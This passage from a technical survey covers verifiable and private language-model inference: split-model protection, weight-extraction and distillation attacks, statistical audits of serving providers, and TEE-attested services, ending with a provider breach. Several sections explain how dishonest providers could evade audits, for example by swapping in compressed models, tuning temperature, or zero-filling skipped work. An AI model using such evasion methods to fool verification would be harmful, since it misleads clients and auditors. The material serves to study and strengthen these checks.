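The same reasoning exposes a weakness in larger splits. If W is square and has no zero singular values, D turns an input into zero exactly when that input is a combination of the k hidden patterns. From D alone, the device can compute the set of these inputs and the set of outputs that K produces from them. It then lacks only a k × k table that matches the inputs to the outputs. For k = 50, this table has 2,500 entries, while K has nearly 17 million. Rounding D to whole numbers blurs the hidden patterns but may not conceal them.

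### Masks and checks

To keep the device from collecting equations, SLIP masks the activations as Slalom does and works modulo a prime p. Before the input arrives, the owner draws a random mask r for each layer and computes c = Dr. It also draws a secret matrix Z with h random rows and computes V = ZD. For each layer,

1. the owner sends a + r,
2. the device returns u, which should equal D(a + r),
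3. the owner tests whether Zu = V(a + r), and aborts if not,
4. the owner computes u − c + Ka = Wa and applies the non-linear step.

Take p = 101, a = (1, 2) and r = (50, 70), so that c = (−20, 20). The owner sends (51, 72), and the device returns (−21, 21), which is (80, 21) modulo 101. Subtracting c gives (−1, 1), and adding Ka = (30, 30) gives the correct result, (29, 31). The device has seen only a uniformly random vector. (The first layer needs no mask, because the device already knows x.)

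Step 3 is Freivalds' check, which limits the chance of accepting a wrong output to at most L/p^h for L layers and a prime p. With 224 layers, a 31-bit prime and h = 2, that is about 5 in 10¹⁷. The check also helps protect the weights. Without it, a device could shift its results by chosen constants and infer weights from the final output, much as a dishonest client does against Gazelle.

### The four definitions

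Jain and colleagues measure a model by its risk, meaning its average loss on the task it was trained for. A copy M₁ is an ε-approximation of M₂ if

risk(M₁) ≤ (1 + ε) · risk(M₂).

(The 2024 paper has 1 − ε here, which would require the copy to be better than the original.) A split is safe if the device's part, D, does not help an attacker copy the model. That is, if an efficient attacker can build an approximation of the model from D and queries to the model, another efficient attacker can build one about as good from queries alone.

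The other three definitions are familiar. Efficiency limits the owner to about a tenth of the work, security requires a simulator for what the device sees, and t-integrity bounds the chance of accepting a wrong output.

SLIP proves that its protocol is secure against a semi-honest device without relying on unproved assumptions, and that the check provides integrity against a malicious device. The proofs cover plain networks that alternate linear and non-linear steps. Transformers also multiply activations by each other, which requires an extended protocol.

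None of the theorems shows that a split is safe. Refael and colleagues hypothesized that every large language model has a safe split, and tested this by attacking Phi-2, a small language model. They removed components and tried to restore the model by fine-tuning the rest on a public dataset for ten epochs. The attack failed when the device had between 92% and 97.5% of the model, and became easier as more of the model was exposed.

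This is fairly weak evidence, because the attacker used a general fine-tuning method and one dataset. An attacker who had worked out the hidden patterns from D would need to train far fewer numbers. Also, many commercial models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an attacker could fill the gap with the strongest components of the public original before training.

### The owner's costs

As in Slalom, preparing fresh masks takes about as much work as the computation they protect, which in SLIP is the device's whole share of the inference. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation. It undercuts SLIP's purpose, which is to save the owner the cost of running the model in the cloud.

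SLIP's time estimate is also too low. It is for a simplified version of Llama 2, with 70 of its 224 matrices split and 1.5% of the operations left to the owner. The estimate is 222 milliseconds for a batch of 32 tokens, including one network delay of 35 milliseconds. But every split layer needs its own exchange, so the 70 delays add up to about 2.5 seconds. For a 300-token letter, these delays alone would take more than 12 minutes. They would matter much less if the owner's part ran in a TEE inside the device.

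Splitting only some layers also creates a leak. In the 2024 protocol, the device runs the unsplit layers alone, so the owner has to send it unmasked activations whenever the next layer is not split. If a split layer is between two unsplit ones, the device has that layer's input and output and can solve for its weights as before. Jain and colleagues avoid this by splitting every layer, which would raise the owner's share in the example to about 5%.

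The estimate also assumes that the owner builds each mask by combining 50 sampled noise vectors. If these come from a small stored pool, a device could submit the same scan 51 times and subtract the first set of masked activations from each of the other 50. The activations cancel, and the 50 differences reveal the space that contains every mask. The device can then filter the masks out, as the server can in *Slalom at the Carnival*.

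Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe attacks of this type on designs other than SLIP in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. In those designs, a TEE masks data with combinations of vectors from a stored pool of ten. For Llama-3 8B, they recovered the secret ordering that protected one layer's weights in about six minutes, using 14,346 queries. A larger pool slowed the attack but did not prevent it. A pool is appealing because fresh masks are slow to prepare. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 3.6 seconds with a pool and 187 seconds when the TEE computed each mask on demand.

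### Disguised weights

Other designs give the device the full set of weights, but disguised. ArrowCloak (2025) rescales each column of a weight matrix, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each, and shuffles the columns. A TEE then removes the effect of these changes from the device's results. The paper that introduced ArrowCloak also broke five earlier schemes, and argued that undoing its disguise is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a standard cryptographic problem of solving linear equations with small random errors.

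*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) shows that both this argument and the scheme fail. Because every column contains a multiple of the same vector, a singular value decomposition reveals that vector's direction. After removing that direction, an attacker can match the columns to those of the public model the owner started from. In six tests, the attack recovered at least 99.92% of the shuffled order without querying the model. The reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

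When Liu and colleagues extended ArrowCloak to 512 secret directions, the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order. Agreement fell to 48%, but the TEE had to do more work. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off across the field, where schemes are either slow with security guarantees or fast but insecure.

### MOSAIC and VECODI

Hiding both the input and the model is harder than hiding either. If a GPU holds W + R and receives x + r, it returns

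(W + R)(x + r) = Wx + Wr + Rx + Rr.

The owner can compute Wr and Rr in advance, but Rx depends on the input. R must therefore look random to the GPU and still be quick for the owner to multiply by. *VeriSplit* (2024), a system for small household devices, instead uses several workers to cancel the masks on the weights. In the simplest such arrangement, one worker holds W + R and another holds R, so together they could recover W.

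MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released in July 2026, hides the input and the model when a trusted GPU passes work to untrusted ones. Merbaum and colleagues, who built the competing system Maverick, report that MOSAIC's privacy relies on both the learning with errors (LWE) and learning parity with noise (LPN) assumptions. MOSAIC adds random noise to the computation, so its outputs are not exact and have a small chance of error. It does not check the results. The trusted GPU takes 43 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 19 to 27 for Maverick.

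*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) protects small networks on microcontrollers, the cheap single-core chips in sensors and appliances. The whole network runs on the device, so it doesn't need to be split. The chip has a TEE called TrustZone-M, but the TEE's protected memory is too small for most networks. VECODI therefore runs the network in ordinary memory that the TEE closes off from the rest of the software. This takes 0.83 milliseconds longer than an unprotected run, an increase of 0.07%.

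The TEE also signs a statement that a particular program read the sensor, ran a particular model and produced a particular result. For example, a clinic can confirm that a patient's heart monitor used the right network to classify a genuine recording, without receiving the recording itself. A bug in the program may break this guarantee, but it doesn't expose the TEE's own keys. Kiri and colleagues assume that the TEE's code has no flaws. They exclude side channels and physical tampering with the chip, but include a thief who copies the device's flash memory.

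| System | Model hidden from the machine | Input hidden | Results checked | What the model's secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | the part that the owner keeps | no | yes | a safe split |
| MOSAIC | yes | yes, from the untrusted GPUs | no | LWE and LPN |
| VECODI | yes | from the party that checks the result | yes | the chip and the TEE's code |

### What the outputs teach

All of these systems still give somebody the output. The definitions of model privacy do not cover what the output reveals about the weights, because any useful service has to return an answer. SLIP's definition of safety can allow even more leakage, because it compares a thief who has D with one who can only send queries. If queries alone were enough to copy a model, every split of it would count as safe, even one that handed over all the weights.

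An attacker can recover some networks just by querying them. In 2024, Canales-Martínez, Shamir and colleagues recovered an image classifier with about 1.2 million parameters from its answers, with a computation that took about 30 minutes on 256 processor cores. The attack works only on simple ReLU networks that return precise numerical scores, so it does not carry over to commercial language models.

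Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of such a model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). That layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score by multiplying a short list of activations by a matrix with one row per token. If there were only one activation and the matrix were the single column (2, 1, 3), every list of scores would be a multiple of (2, 1, 3), so one list would be enough to recover the column up to its scale. With 1,024 activations, slightly more than 1,024 lists are enough to recover the number of activations and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix.

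OpenAI's service returned only the few highest scores for each request. The team read the rest a few at a time by using a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens, so each complete list took thousands of requests. Recovering the last layers of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, cost less than $20 in all, though the attack did not reveal the earlier layers. The team estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

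A competitor may be able to copy a model's behaviour without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the original model's answers. This works even if the service returns only text. In 2023, a Stanford team trained Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples that cost less than $500 to generate with an OpenAI model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

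Refael and colleagues know of no rigorous defence against copying a model by querying it, only ad hoc measures such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. VECODI uses hardware to enforce a limit, so the device runs the network only as often as the model's owner has authorised, but the owner has to decide how many runs are safe. An online service can withhold scores and cap the requests from each account, but someone with many accounts can easily get around the cap. The exchanges Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 per account, so the company also looks for suspicious patterns across its traffic and has tightened its checks on who opens an account.

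## Statistical and sampled checks of language-model services

Most companies that charge per request for language models run them in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and return only text. The strongest integrity guarantees so far require providers to change this setup, usually by serving an integer version of the model and often by also producing proofs. Other methods require little change to the service, but their checks are not exact. They are used to detect signs that the provider ran something other than the advertised model, and researchers measure how often those signs appear.

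### Why "wrong" needs a tolerance

Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they still round, and a language model adds up thousands of terms at a time. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU is processing together. The same notes from the clinic can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the service is.

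These differences matter when two tokens have almost the same score, because they can change which token is chosen, and all later tokens depend on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The runs produced 80 different outputs, although the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

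The same lab showed in 2025 how to remove much of this variation with batch-invariant kernels, GPU routines that give the same result however many requests they process together. An auditor with the same model, software and type of GPU could then repeat a run and require an identical answer. But Karvonen and colleagues expect real services to keep using several types of GPU and their own software, so auditors will still have to allow for harmless differences.

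Random sampling is a larger problem. If the provider draws each token at random, the model could produce almost any text, so an auditor who doesn't know the random choices can judge only whether the text is typical of the model.

These checks have to define a "wrong" output as one that is further from a reference run than honest machines' outputs usually are. The auditor measures this distance, compares it with a threshold set from runs on trusted hardware, and accepts some false alarms. These checks replace the proven bound t in t-integrity, which holds for every server, with a measured miss rate that applies only to the tested substitutions.

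Such tests can also find mistakes. When Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model in 2025, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference in how the model called tools. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had kept its service from picking the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

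### Re-running a reply with the same seed

An auditor who has the weights can check a finished reply in one pass, typically at three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token. DiFR uses this pass to recompute the token scores, and removes most of the randomness by having the provider and auditor share a random seed.

Common serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the provider returns the second token. An auditor with a different GPU might compute scores of 2.01 and 1.49, which lead to the same choice. But a provider that secretly runs a compressed copy might get scores of 2.2 and 1.3, for totals of 2.5 and 2.4, and return the first token. The auditor expected the second, so it records the gap between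 its own totals, 2.59 − 2.31 = 0.28.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each figure is the chance that a batch from the altered service scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing.

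| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

One 300-token referral letter is nearly enough for an auditor to detect weights rounded to 4 bits. The auditor needs thousands of tokens to detect a compressed attention cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Even with 10,000 tokens, the auditor cannot reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. A score that gives more weight to rare large gaps is better at detecting small deviations.

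A test simpler than DiFR measures how unlikely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the advertised model. A provider can pass it with a compressed model by adjusting the temperature until the average matches. On Llama 3.1 8B, this made the test little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the compression, because changing the temperature does not make the tokens match those the advertised model would produce with the shared seed.

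The auditor must have the weights, know exactly how the provider samples, and be able to set the seed. An auditor who can't set the seed can request replies at temperature zero, where the provider should always take the highest-scoring token, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could then run the full model only for those requests. They have not tested DiFR with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

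A November 2025 audit applied the temperature-zero version of the test to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens for each. Groq's results were close to the uncompressed reference, and SiliconFlow's matched an 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra wrapped the user's text in an older system prompt and message format, which probably explains much of their difference. The audit shows that services sold under one model name did not all compute the same function, but it doesn't show that any of them cheated.

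### Fingerprints of the activations

Tokens provide little evidence of the computation that produced them, since even a compressed model usually picks the same token as the original. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the provider also return a short fingerprint of its activations. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding mostly affects small ones. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. For example, the values 3 and 5 at positions 1 and 2 lie on 1 + 2x, so the coefficients 1 and 2 are enough to recover both values. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kB for all the last-layer activations it covers in an 8-billion-parameter model.

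The auditor processes the finished text with its own copy of the model and compares the values. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas are too far apart. Honest runs on different GPUs and software never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with a different model had at least 125, and runs with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply had at least 67.

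Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests of TOPLOC, but they chose the thresholds after looking at the same kind of data. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by a random projection and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

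Neither fingerprint shows which model wrote the text. A provider can have a small model write the text, run the advertised model over it once, and return genuine fingerprints. This saves money because one pass over a known text needs less GPU time than writing it token by token. An auditor can prevent this by combining the fingerprint with the seed test, which checks each choice of token.

### SVIP: a test that does not need the model

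DiFR and TOPLOC are of little direct use to a clinic with a laptop, since checking a reply requires running the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the client a small test that runs in under 0.01 seconds. The provider compresses the last-layer activations for the prompt into a vector of about 4 kB. A small network on the client's side predicts a label from this vector, and the client compares it with the correct label, which it computes directly from the prompt. A trusted platform trains the test on activations from the advertised model, so the prediction should fail with vectors from other models.

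A provider that can compute the label can defeat the basic test by searching for a vector that produces it, without running any language model. This attack worked 99.90% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a secret that the platform gives only to the client. Ong and colleagues object that a provider could obtain secrets by signing up as a client. Sun and colleagues plan for secrets to leak gradually, and estimate that one round of training is enough for 80 to 120 million queries.

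With the secret, the test wrongly flags an honest provider in 3.49% of queries on average and accepts a smaller substitute in fewer than 3%. One failed test is not enough to accuse a provider. If the errors are independent, an honest provider would fail five or more of ten tests in about one of every 90,000 such sets. But because the vector depends only on the prompt, a provider could run the advertised model on the clinic's notes and use a smaller model to write the letter.

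### Checking a random sample of the work

All of these checks become more affordable if the auditor examines only part of the work. Suppose a share σ of the work is bad, and the auditor picks k pieces independently and at random. Each pick misses the bad work with probability 1 − σ, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k.

With σ = 0.5 and k = 20, the chance that the auditor misses the cheating is about one in a million. With σ = 0.01 and k = 100, it is about 37%, and the auditor would need 1,375 picks to reduce it to one in a million. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching a provider that cheats often than one that cheats rarely.

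The formula holds only if the check of each piece is reliable and the provider cannot change its work after learning what the auditor picked. Commit-and-audit systems such as CommitLLM (2026) meet the second condition by having the provider attach a short commitment to every reply. The provider reveals parts of its record only if somebody audits that reply.

The design by Anchuri and colleagues opens random paths from output to input. The client recomputes each activation on a path from the committed weights and the previous layer's committed activations. Checking isolated activations at random would work less well, because two models often compute similar values in their early layers.

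Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same computer. The client checks the openings in about 12 milliseconds, but they take up 3.4 MB and reveal some of the weights.

The guarantee is much weaker than a proof's. It covers only a server that runs a different model and commits to that model's true activations. Anchuri and colleagues leave open whether their approach can protect language models against arbitrary cheating. If a server falsifies only one of the 32,000 scores in Llama 2's last layer, a random path starts there with probability 1/32,000. With this value of σ, the formula gives about 22,000 paths for the client to have an even chance of noticing. Maverick avoids this problem by spreading every error over many positions before it samples.

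The team also tried to forge activations that would pass. None of about 3.5 million paths through the forged activations of Llama-2-7B came close to passing. However, these paths came from fewer than 800 forgeries on about two dozen short prompts, so the result is stronger evidence about that method of forging than about forgery in general.

### Test tokens inside a private prompt

An encrypted protocol that already hides the prompt from the server can also hide test inputs. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) insert three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and set the model's attention so that the extra tokens and the real ones do not affect each other. The client compares the server's scores for the extra tokens with the correct scores in a public table, and needs neither the model nor a GPU. A trusted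 party has to compute the table in advance.

The scores identify a model very precisely. The summed differences across all scores were at most 10.9 for honest runs and at least 471 after a single step of fine-tuning on one text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a server guessing the three positions is right about once in 168 million attempts.

But a server that skips only some of the work can avoid detection without knowing the positions. The sampling formula applies here with k = 3. If the server leaves out a random tenth of the tokens in one forward pass, it goes undetected with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. The client would need more than 130 test tokens to reduce this probability to one in a million. But the client would soon catch a server that did this in every pass of a long reply, because the client chooses new positions each time.

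A server trying to falsify the answer may do better by altering only the scores of the real tokens. The encrypted attention settings distinguish these from the test tokens, and with fully homomorphic encryption the server could use those settings in its computation. This would save the server no work, but the client would accept a false answer, as with the broken hidden tests of VERITAS.

Pal and colleagues also describe a version that adds noise. With SIGMA, the two-server system mentioned earlier, this version runs one forward pass of Llama-2-7B about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method. The privacy protocol accounts for most of the remaining overhead, so the approach makes sense mainly for clients that want privacy anyway.

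### FlashProve-Next and the meaning of a threshold

The methods above need public weights, or openings that reveal some of the weights. FlashProve-Next, a November 2026 proposal by the independent researcher Liang Song, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs so that a provider can keep its weights and system prompt secret. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and commits to the intermediate values of each reply. It then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. So far this is practical only for small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, with 153 samples, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

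The proof shows that less than a share σ of the computation, measured by the work it takes, is bad, and it sets a similar limit for wrongly chosen tokens. Both limits are one half by default. Song writes that a provider may therefore skip just under half of the computation on every response and still be accepted.

The promise permits that much, but the sampling is stricter. By default, the system draws 105 samples from each of three pools (work on the prompt, work on the reply, and the choice of tokens), and every sample has to pass. Under the formula, a provider that skipped 49% of the work in one pool would pass with probability 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2 in 10³¹. One that skipped 10% would pass about once in 64,000 attempts, and one that skipped 1% would pass 35% of the time.

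The number of attempts matters because a hash chooses the samples, so the provider can privately retry by changing a random value in its commitment. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, which is why it requires 105 samples per pool, though 20 might seem enough. Lowering the threshold to 10% with the same protection raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

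A provider can also make skipped work look correct by filling the gaps with zeros, because each piece is checked against its own inputs and any matrix times zero is zero. In one experiment, a provider that skipped 38% of the computation this way had only about 0.01% of its work counted as bad. FlashProve-Next now also counts a piece as bad if the steps shortly before it are bad, which raises the figure to 38%. Song describes a more elaborate trick that this rule does not stop. A provider that zeroes the data for earlier tokens above a certain layer could save an estimated 70% of the work on a prompt, with only about 4% counted as bad. A check of 105 samples would miss this about once in 70 attempts. Song considers the trick too exotic to defend against, and nobody has measured how it affects the replies.

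### When a missing proof reveals something

A tolerance can also leak a provider's secrets. If rounding errors occasionally push an honest run outside the tolerance, the provider cannot prove that reply. Whether this happens depends on the hidden activations, which depend on the secret system prompt, so a client who sees that a proof is missing learns something about both.

Song argues that even very rare failures rule out strict zero knowledge. If about one reply in a million fails for this reason, a client who sends a million well-chosen requests has a substantial advantage in telling two possible secrets apart. Other clients' requests in the same batch also affect the rounding, so a missing proof could reveal something about those requests. If the provider called the failure an outage, the outage would reveal the same information.

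A wider fixed tolerance does not reliably prevent such failures. The common 16-bit format bf16 stores numbers between 512 and 1,024 in steps of 4, so 999 becomes 1,000. A model that subtracts 999 from 1,000 then gets 0 instead of 1, a 100% error from ordinary rounding. A client can look for prompts that cause such cancellations.

FlashProve-Next instead calculates the largest error that the hardware's rounding rules allow for each operation on its given inputs. For this subtraction, the limit depends on the sizes of 1,000 and 999, not on the small result. An honest run always passes if the hardware and software follow the declared rules. Tests on five models produced no false rejections across about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products, but measurements in another configuration showed that this condition does not always hold.

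### A server that adapts

A measured detection rate, unlike t-integrity, does not cover a server that has studied the check. For example, a provider can defeat the test of how unlikely the tokens are by adjusting the temperature, and can defeat SVIP by searching directly for the right vector, without knowing SVIP's secret.

A provider can also adapt by cheating only when it does not expect an audit. An auditor can make this harder by choosing which replies to check after the provider has sent them, as commit-and-audit systems do.

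A server that stays within the tolerance is harder to catch. Suppose it runs the advertised model but deletes the word "no" from "no allergy to penicillin" in one letter. When the auditor re-runs the text, a single token looks wrong, but honest machines produce such tokens too. In the DiFR tests with Llama 3.1 8B, about 4 tokens in 10,000 from honest runs were ones that the auditor's own calculation had ruled out. If these are spread evenly, about one honest 300-token letter in nine contains at least one. An auditor who rejected every such letter would often accuse honest providers. Averaging over thousands of tokens would avoid this but miss the deleted word.

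Maverick would almost certainly catch the same deletion, but it requires the provider to serve a whole-number model. The weaker tests may be enough to deter a provider that only wants to save money. Such a provider gains little by cheating on 1% of its letters, and if it cheats on half of them, an auditor who can reliably judge single letters will almost certainly find out from a random sample of 20.

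## Attested hardware in commercial services

Sampled checks compare a provider's numbers with a reference run, so they have to allow for rounding differences between GPUs, which occur even when the provider is honest. A TEE makes the comparison unnecessary if the clinic knows which program wrote its letter and that nobody could interfere with the program while it ran.

Companies can now offer attested inference for large language models because recent Nvidia GPUs have a protected mode. Slalom's enclave had to mask everything it sent to the unprotected GPU, whereas in the newer services the processor and the GPU are both protected and encrypt the traffic between them. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), measured an overhead of under 7% for typical requests to language models. Some of them work for Phala, which sells such a service. Even if the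 true overhead were several times higher, it would be far smaller than that of a zero-knowledge proof.

### From source code to an encrypted prompt

Before any request arrives, the operator publishes the source code of the program that will handle prompts. Ideally the build is reproducible, meaning anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then compute the program's fingerprint, a hash of the compiled file, without relying on the operator.

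When the machine starts, the processor hashes each component c before running it, and updates a running value m:

m ← H(m, c).

This is called measured boot. For a toy example, let H(m, c) = 3m + c modulo 7, and start from m = 0. Loading component 2 and then component 5 gives 2 and then 4. If the operator replaces component 5 with 6, the final value is 5, and if the operator loads the original components in the opposite order, it is 3. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different sequence of components that ends at the same value.

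The program then generates a pair of keys inside the TEE. As Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, explains, the private key exists nowhere else, and it disappears when the machine restarts. The processor signs an attestation that covers the fingerprint m, the public key pk and a random number n chosen by the clinic:

a = Sign(m, pk, n).

Before it sends any patient notes, the clinic's software

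1. checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, using certificates from the manufacturer,
2. checks that m is the fingerprint of a program it accepts,
3. checks that n is the number it just sent, so the attestation is not an old one,
4. encrypts the notes under pk, along with a secret key for the reply.

The attestation's signature has to cover the public key pk. Otherwise the operator could get a genuine attestation from a TEE, substitute its own public key for pk, and decrypt everything the clinic sent.

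The operator could also show auditors one program and run another for selected clients. A public log prevents this if nobody can delete or change its entries and the clinic's software accepts only fingerprints that appear in it. The log serves the same purpose as the public page where a server posts its commitment to a secret network.

### One mechanism, four guarantees

If every part of this chain works, the clinic gets integrity, because only the attested program has the reply key and can write a reply that decrypts correctly. The clinic also gets input privacy, because the operator handles only encrypted text. The clinic's software rejects a tampered reply whatever the notes contain, so the operator learns nothing about the notes from a rejection.

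The model's owner can also use attestation, by storing the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a TEE that proves it is running the right program. This hides the weights from the machine's owner. The clinic never receives the weights, so model privacy against the client holds as long as the program returns only the output. None of the cryptographic systems gives all four guarantees at close to this speed.

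Each guarantee has several conditions, though, and different people are responsible for them.

| Part of the chain | What it contributes | What the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measured boot and signature | identifies the program that the machine loaded | the makers of the processor and the GPU |
| Key inside the attestation | lets only that program read the prompt and write the reply | the program's handling of its keys |
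| Reproducible build | links the fingerprint to published source code | the compiler, and somebody who repeats the build |
| Review of the source | shows whether the program leaks prompts | the reviewers |
| Settings and weights included in m | shows that the program runs the advertised model | the operator, for anything left out of m |
| Public log | shows every client the same list of programs | somebody who watches the log |

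Bednar argues that the first row is a reasonable bet. A chip maker could in principle enable a provider to sign false attestations, but discovery would destroy the chip maker's reputation, and Intel has no reason to take that risk for a small inference company. The argument is weaker when a government asks for the false attestations, or when the chip maker and the provider are the same company.

### Who offers it in late 2026

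Apple both makes the hardware and runs the service for Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, which handles requests too large for an iPhone or a Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build and record its fingerprint in a public log. The user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested software is in the log. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, and Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Outsiders can inspect the code closely, but they have to trust Apple for the chip, the server and the device that does the checking.

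Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It uses Google's own AI chips, along with TEEs on AMD processors. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed it that year and found, among other problems, a timing leak that could sometimes link a request to a user. Google considered the risk low.

Meta has built a similar service for WhatsApp, and Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, describe one at TikTok.

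In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added a confidential mode to Model Vault, its service for businesses that runs Cohere's models on machines reserved for one customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the new mode combines Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs and costs nothing extra. Cohere says that every reply comes with an attestation report. It has registered the expected fingerprints with an Intel service, which can confirm that a machine started in the approved configuration. Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check whether it logs or exports data. Until it does, customers can confirm that the approved program is running but have to trust Cohere about what the program does. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only when the machine starts.

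OpenAI's Private Inference is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The product page lists it as an alpha version, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. A companion system scans for misuse without storing customers' data. Such a scanner has to read the prompt inside the TEE and may have to send some information outside it, so the service's privacy depends partly on what the scanner is allowed to send. An auditor would need to see the scanner's code as well as the model server's.

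*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design that aims to protect users' data and the company's model weights with the same hardware. For companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, hiding the weights may matter as much as hiding the prompts. The design is not yet a service, so customers have nothing to verify.

Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice mostly run open-weight models and advertise their use of TEEs. Their attestations and much of their code are public. Andrew Miller, the researcher who reviewed this market in November, maintains a dashboard that tests about twenty such providers every day. As a result, outsiders know a good deal about how these services fail.

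### Two million prompts with planted secrets

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), which revealed some of the failures, tested what happened to prompts without examining anyone's code. HD Moore and colleagues at the security company Dragos sent two million prompts over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so anyone who tried the keys revealed which prompt they had come from.

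A login attempt is strong evidence that somebody read the prompt and misused it, but a thief may ignore the keys, so the absence of an attempt is much weaker evidence that nobody did. If an intruder tries one stolen key in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts will miss the theft about 90% of the time, while a test with 100,000 will almost certainly detect it. Three is therefore the minimum number of breached providers. When several companies handled the same prompt, a used key also doesn't show which one leaked it.

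Moore also found providers that ignored zero-data-retention settings, which are supposed to stop them from storing prompts after answering. OpenRouter withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model), some only as a precaution. It now requires evidence before restoring the status, is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, and plans to run tests like Moore's continuously. A retention policy would not have stopped the thefts, because a privacy setting is no help once an intruder is inside the provider's systems (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

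A TEE should help in exactly that situation, which makes one of the affected companies surprising.

### Phala: a server that bypassed the protection

OpenRouter did not name the three providers it dropped, though it links to an incident report by Phala. According to Miller, the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and Phala sells only TEE-based inference. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

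The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode meant for testing, so prompts passed through it without the protection that Phala advertised, and the intruder did not have to break a TEE. The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was also outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software in bypass mode.

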